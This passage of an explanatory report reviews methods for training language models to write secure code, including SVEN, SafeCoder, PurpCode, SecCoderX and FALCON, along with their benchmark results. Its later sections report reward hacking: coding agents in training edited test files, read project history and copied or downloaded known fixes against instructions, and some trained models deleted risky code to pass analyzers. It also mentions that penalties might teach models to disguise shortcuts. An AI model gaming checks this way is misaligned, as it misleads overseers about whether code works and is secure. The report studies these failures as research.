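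The samples are small, and each result comes from a single run. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.7 on pull requests is clearly larger than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 also judged its own findings, which may have biased the results in its favor, and the researchers did not check its verdicts against human judgments at scale.

The study doesn't measure false alarms either, because a finding that matches no known vulnerability may still be real. A false alarm mostly wastes a human reader's time, but it could do more harm, as Semgrep's mistaken warnings did on BaxBench, if the harness passes findings straight back to a coding agent. The Airbnb agents only reported problems, so their results don't show how many programs would be both working and secure after another agent acted on the reports.

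## Using results to train models

Better instructions and checks don't change the model itself, but developers who can adjust its weights (the numbers it learned in training) can also use test results to train it to write secure code more often. Only the model's maker can do this fully, unless the model is open.

One way is fine-tuning. The developer collects examples of good code, such as solutions that passed every test, and adjusts the weights until the model is more likely to produce similar code. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to the same task and an automatic grader gives each one a reward. A common version, called GRPO, compares each solution's reward with those of the other solutions:

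$$A = \frac{r - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here r is the solution's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all the solutions earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task. That could happen often if only code that passes both functional and security tests earns a reward, since for 252 of LSCBench's 450 tasks, none of six models produced secure code.

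A reward can also be too easy to earn. In *SecureCodeRL* (2026), functional tests determined 60% of the reward and Bandit's warnings determined the other 40%. Bandit flagged nothing in the pilot evaluation, so every program received the full security score and that part of the reward could not distinguish good code from bad.

### Learning from vulnerable and fixed code

SVEN, an early method by He and Vechev in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), learns from pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a security fix. He and Vechev checked the pairs by hand because many supposed fixes also contained unrelated changes. They kept 803 pairs in Python, C and C++, covering nine types of weakness. Training on about 19 times as many unchecked pairs gave worse results for both security and functional correctness.

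SVEN leaves the model's weights alone. It trains a prefix, a short series of extra numbers that the model processes before the user's code. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards vulnerable code. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + w_{\text{CT}}\,L_{\text{CT}} + w_{\text{KL}}\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term falls as each prefix makes its own version of the changed code more likely. The second falls as the two prefixes' predictions for that code move apart. The third penalizes any departure from the original model's predictions on code that the fix did not change, to preserve the ability to write working code. The two weights w set the balance among the three terms.

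Training raised the share of secure programs written by CodeGen-2.7B, an open model, from 59.1% to 92.3% in 18 scenarios adapted from Pearce and colleagues' test. The study used CodeQL to check the programs but not to select the training pairs, so the check was independent of the training signal. The model's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 14.0% to 11.7%. Because security and correctness were measured on different tasks, the study does not show how many programs were both working and secure.

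He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, extended the idea to models that follow written requests. Their method, SafeCoder, fine-tunes the model on a mixture of security pairs and ordinary examples. To find more pairs, they filtered 145 million changes on GitHub and kept those where CodeQL's warnings disappeared after the change. This produced 465 new samples, or 1,268 with SVEN's data included. For each pair, the model learns from this loss:

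$$L = -\sum_t m^{\text{sec}}_t \log P(o^{\text{sec}}_t) \;-\; \sum_t m^{\text{vul}}_t \log\left(1-P(o^{\text{vul}}_t)\right)$$

Here P is the probability the model gives each token, based on the request and the preceding code. The mask m is 1 where the two versions differ and 0 elsewhere. In one pair, both functions create an encryption key, with 2,048 bits in the secure version and 1,024 in the vulnerable one. Training makes the model more likely to write 2,048 and less likely to write 1,024, without changing how it treats the rest of the function.

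Six open models trained with SafeCoder wrote secure code 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 59% to 70% after the same training without the security pairs. Their HumanEval scores fell by one to three points. CodeQL both selected the new training pairs and evaluated the results, so the evaluation was not independent. On types of weakness missing from the training data, only one of four models improved clearly, from 57.7% to 67.4%.

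### Secure scores from broken code

SVEN and SafeCoder looked much worse when Dai and colleagues ran functional tests and static analyzers on the same programs. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the two methods generally lowered the share of programs that passed both checks.

Dai and colleagues examined what happened to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite programs that originally worked but had a security flaw. The published percentages imply that there were 146 of these. SVEN turned 69 of them into programs that no longer worked but passed the analyzers. In about 52 of the 69, the model had left out the risky code, and in six it had written nonsense. SafeCoder produced 20 such cases, of which 12 had code missing and five still contained a vulnerability that the analyzers had missed.

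A security score counts all of these as improvements, but a joint score gives them no credit. The joint score also falls when programs that had been both working and secure stop working, as 59% did with SVEN and 28% with SafeCoder. Some of them might have failed in a simple rerun too, because the researchers had selected programs that worked the first time. But that selection can't explain why the joint pass rate fell across the whole benchmark.

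Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*. They used SVEN's data to edit a small part of a model's weights directly, which took less than two minutes with the best method. Security improved by 15% to 25%, but the models became worse at general programming. Adding a round of training on working code then raised HumanEval scores by 12 to 16 points over the best editing method and kept most of the security gain.

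### Training a model to reason about security

In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained models to go through the relevant security rules before writing code. Amazon supported the work through a competition in which the team won the prize for defenders.

In the first stage, the model receives a task with security rules and hints about the likely weakness, and writes eight answers. The researchers discard the answers that fail automatic checks and fine-tune the model on one that passes. For a task that involves loading YAML, the model should mention the danger of unchecked input in its reasoning and choose the safe loading function. Kimi K3 did not make the equivalent choice in its import service.

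The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyzer, grades the security tasks. Liu and colleagues found that a simple reward for code without warnings could teach a model to write no code at all. They changed the reward to:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{code present, no warning} \\ 0.8 & \text{refusal without code} \\ 0 & \text{code with a warning} \end{cases}$$

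A refusal still receives some reward because the training also includes malicious requests that the model should refuse. Other tasks reward code that passes functional tests or penalize needless refusals. But the security tasks do not check whether the code works, so a harmless program that does the wrong thing can receive the full reward. The table shows the results, in percent, for a 14-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2.5.

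| Benchmark | What it measures | Security judge | Before | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | Secure | CodeGuru | 64.9 | 68.2 | 76.6 |
| CodeLMSec | Secure | CodeQL | 39.6 | 54.7 | 98.4 |
| CWEval (Python) | Working and secure | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval+ | Working | None | 79.9 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| MBPP+ | Working | None | 68.5 | 64.0 | 66.4 |

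The gain on CyberSecEval is the weakest evidence, because CodeGuru both supplied the training reward and scored that benchmark. A separate tool, CodeQL, scored CodeLMSec, where the model's result rose to almost 100%. But the model gained only four points on CWEval, the one benchmark here that requires code to both work and be secure. All the CWEval scores in this comparison are multiples of four, which suggests that there were 25 tasks and that the model passed one more after training.

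PurpCode therefore seems to avoid most of the functional damage that Dai and colleagues found, but there is little evidence that it produces more code that both works and is secure. SafeCoder's CWEval score in the same comparison was only 20%. The test may have been unfair, because Liu and colleagues started with a model already trained to follow instructions, a use that SafeCoder's developers said it did not cover.

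### Using a vulnerability detector as the reward

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the static analyzer with a second language model, the reward model. Their method, SecCoderX, first trains the reward model to decide whether a program contains a particular type of weakness. The reward model learns from labelled code and explanations written by GPT-4.1, then from reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. On four sets of labelled code, it caught an average of 81% of the vulnerable programs, and 59% of its warnings were correct.

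The researchers chose a model over the analyzers they tried because it was faster, more accurate, and able to judge code that doesn't compile on its own. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro use existing collections of vulnerable code to write roughly 24,000 coding requests likely to lead to a vulnerability.

These requests had no functional tests. Wu, Du and colleagues instead compared each new program with the one that the model had written for the same request before training:

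$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}})$$

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer has the correct format, and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability, and 0 otherwise.
- r_len is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits.
- r_ast measures how similar the program's structure is to the original, from 0 to 1.

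A secure program with the same length and structure as the original earns 8 points, and a vulnerable one of the same length earns 2. An empty program earns −3, so deleting everything scores worse than leaving the flaw in place, which discourages the behavior that Dai and colleagues described. But a secure program that is more than 50% longer than the original earns between −3 and −7, even if it needs the extra code for protection. The formula also rewards similarity to the original whether or not the original worked.

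The table shows the results before and after training. The first two columns give the average percentage of functional requirements met, counting vulnerable programs as zero. The last column gives the percentage of ordinary programming problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | CyberSecEval | CWEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 21.0 → 25.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 26.0 → 28.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 26.5 → 29.5 | 30.4 → 34.3 | 75.0 → 77.7 |
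| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.0 → 37.3 | 32.9 → 34.3 | 79.9 → 82.7 |

The reward model did not score any of these results, so the final scoring was independent of the training signal. Wu, Du and colleagues report an overall improvement of about 10% relative to the starting scores, or two to three and a half points. Most of it comes from CyberSecEval, where pattern matching was used to check security and Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether the code met the request. CWEval runs functional tests, but it has only 119 tasks, and the changes in its scores are small enough to be due to chance.

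SecCoderX preserved the models' general programming ability, while SafeCoder halved Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's CWEval score in the same comparison. The later methods have therefore largely solved the problem of broken code, but their joint gains are modest, and both studies used small models that are now old.

### Rewards from running the code

A training signal can improve without the code becoming any more secure. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, measured this with four kinds of feedback. GPT-5.4 mini used each kind to revise its code over five rounds on CWEval. The researchers compared the improvement shown by each kind of feedback with the improvement on CWEval's hidden tests of function and security.

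| Feedback | Reported improvement in security | Improvement in working, secure code |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| Attack tests with expected results written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |

FALCON is the researchers' own method. One model writes scripts that attack the new code, but does not decide what the correct result is. The system runs the scripts and records what the code does. It then uses fixed rules to check the record for signs of a successful attack, and a language model judges the unclear cases. Judging a record is easier than finding a flaw by reading the code. GPT-5.2 judged 88% of such records correctly, but only 61% of programs when it had just the source code.

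The experiment changed only the code, but developers can also use the same signals as rewards to train models. Le and colleagues trained two small Qwen models this way. Every model improved on the reward it was trained with, but FALCON led to better results on the hidden tests than a static analyzer or a trained reward model did. Combining FALCON with either of them worked better still. In training, only the fixed rules can mark code as insecure, because repeated false alarms could push a model towards overcautious code that does less. The drawback is that a vulnerable program earns the full security reward if none of the attacks exposes the flaw.

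Developers can also train models with the kind of tests that benchmarks use. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 679 training tasks from past vulnerability fixes in 344 projects. An AI agent wrote the security tests. They check whether an attack succeeds, whatever method the code uses to stop it, so a page that refuses an intruder and one that redirects the intruder can both pass. At least one test must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one.

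Where the original developers had also written security tests, the generated tests reduced wrongful rejections of secure code by 83%. Training on either set of tests improved Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, much more at writing working code than at writing secure code. The generated tests raised its functional pass rate by 19.7 points and its security pass rate by 6.2, while the human-written tests raised them by 14.9 and 4.4 points.

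### When cheating earns the reward

When an agent copies a known fix, its benchmark score is misleading. If that run is then used for training, it can also teach the model to copy again. Wang and colleagues found copying in 16% of 5,174 SusVibes runs, and in up to 40% of one model's runs, although the instructions forbade it. Some agents found the original code in their harness's files.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often agents took such shortcuts in training before its developers added safeguards. They read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%, and downloaded the known fix in 1.9%. The safeguards included hiding the history, restricting the network and withholding the tests until grading.

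Developers disagree about what to do when a shortcut still passes the tests. In the training that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, a model judge reviewed solutions that had passed, and those confirmed as cheating earned no reward. Lu, Mao and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent argue in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) that such penalties can teach a model to disguise its shortcuts, and that false accusations penalize good solutions. They leave the reward in place and repair the faulty task while training continues. This removes the incentive to hide shortcuts, but the model still earns rewards for the shortcut until the repair is ready.

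### Keeping test tasks out of training

Once a model has trained on a benchmark's tasks, a higher score no longer shows that it will write more secure code elsewhere, because it may have just learned those particular fixes. Developers therefore need separate tasks for training and for the final test, and a third set if they want to compare versions during development. For example, He and Vechev set aside some of SVEN's scenarios for development and left them out of the reported results.

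Training data can still contain test problems after exact copies are removed. Liu and colleagues excluded code from several test benchmarks and searched their training requests for text that overlapped with the tests. They found none, but such a search can miss the same problem in different words. LSCBench's tasks would be especially easy to leak because each vulnerability appears in three sizes. A model trained on one size would have an advantage on the other two, so all three should be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

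Newly generated tasks can replace test tasks that models have already seen, and developers can train on collections built for that purpose, such as AuraForge's, instead of SusVibes. This helps only if the training and test tasks don't contain the same vulnerabilities. SafeCoder's results are a reason to also test some types of weakness that were absent from training. New tasks with familiar weaknesses show whether a model can apply what it practised, but not whether it has become more careful in general.

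### What developers have made public

The methods with detailed public results come mostly from universities and use small open models. Developers of commercial products have said less. In February 2023, GitHub introduced a filter to stop Copilot from suggesting some kinds of insecure code. According to *Large Language Models for Code*, the filter covered three types of weakness at the time, and GitHub described it only briefly, without an evaluation. Tencent's work and the Beam report explain how to protect rewards in coding tasks generally, but they do not show that either developer trained a model for security. The PurpCode team warns that its results are experimental and do not guarantee that a model is ready for production.

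None of these publications links a score on a secure-coding benchmark to a change in a released product. Newer models score higher on SusVibes, but the cause could be security training, better general programming ability, or fixes memorized from training data. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.
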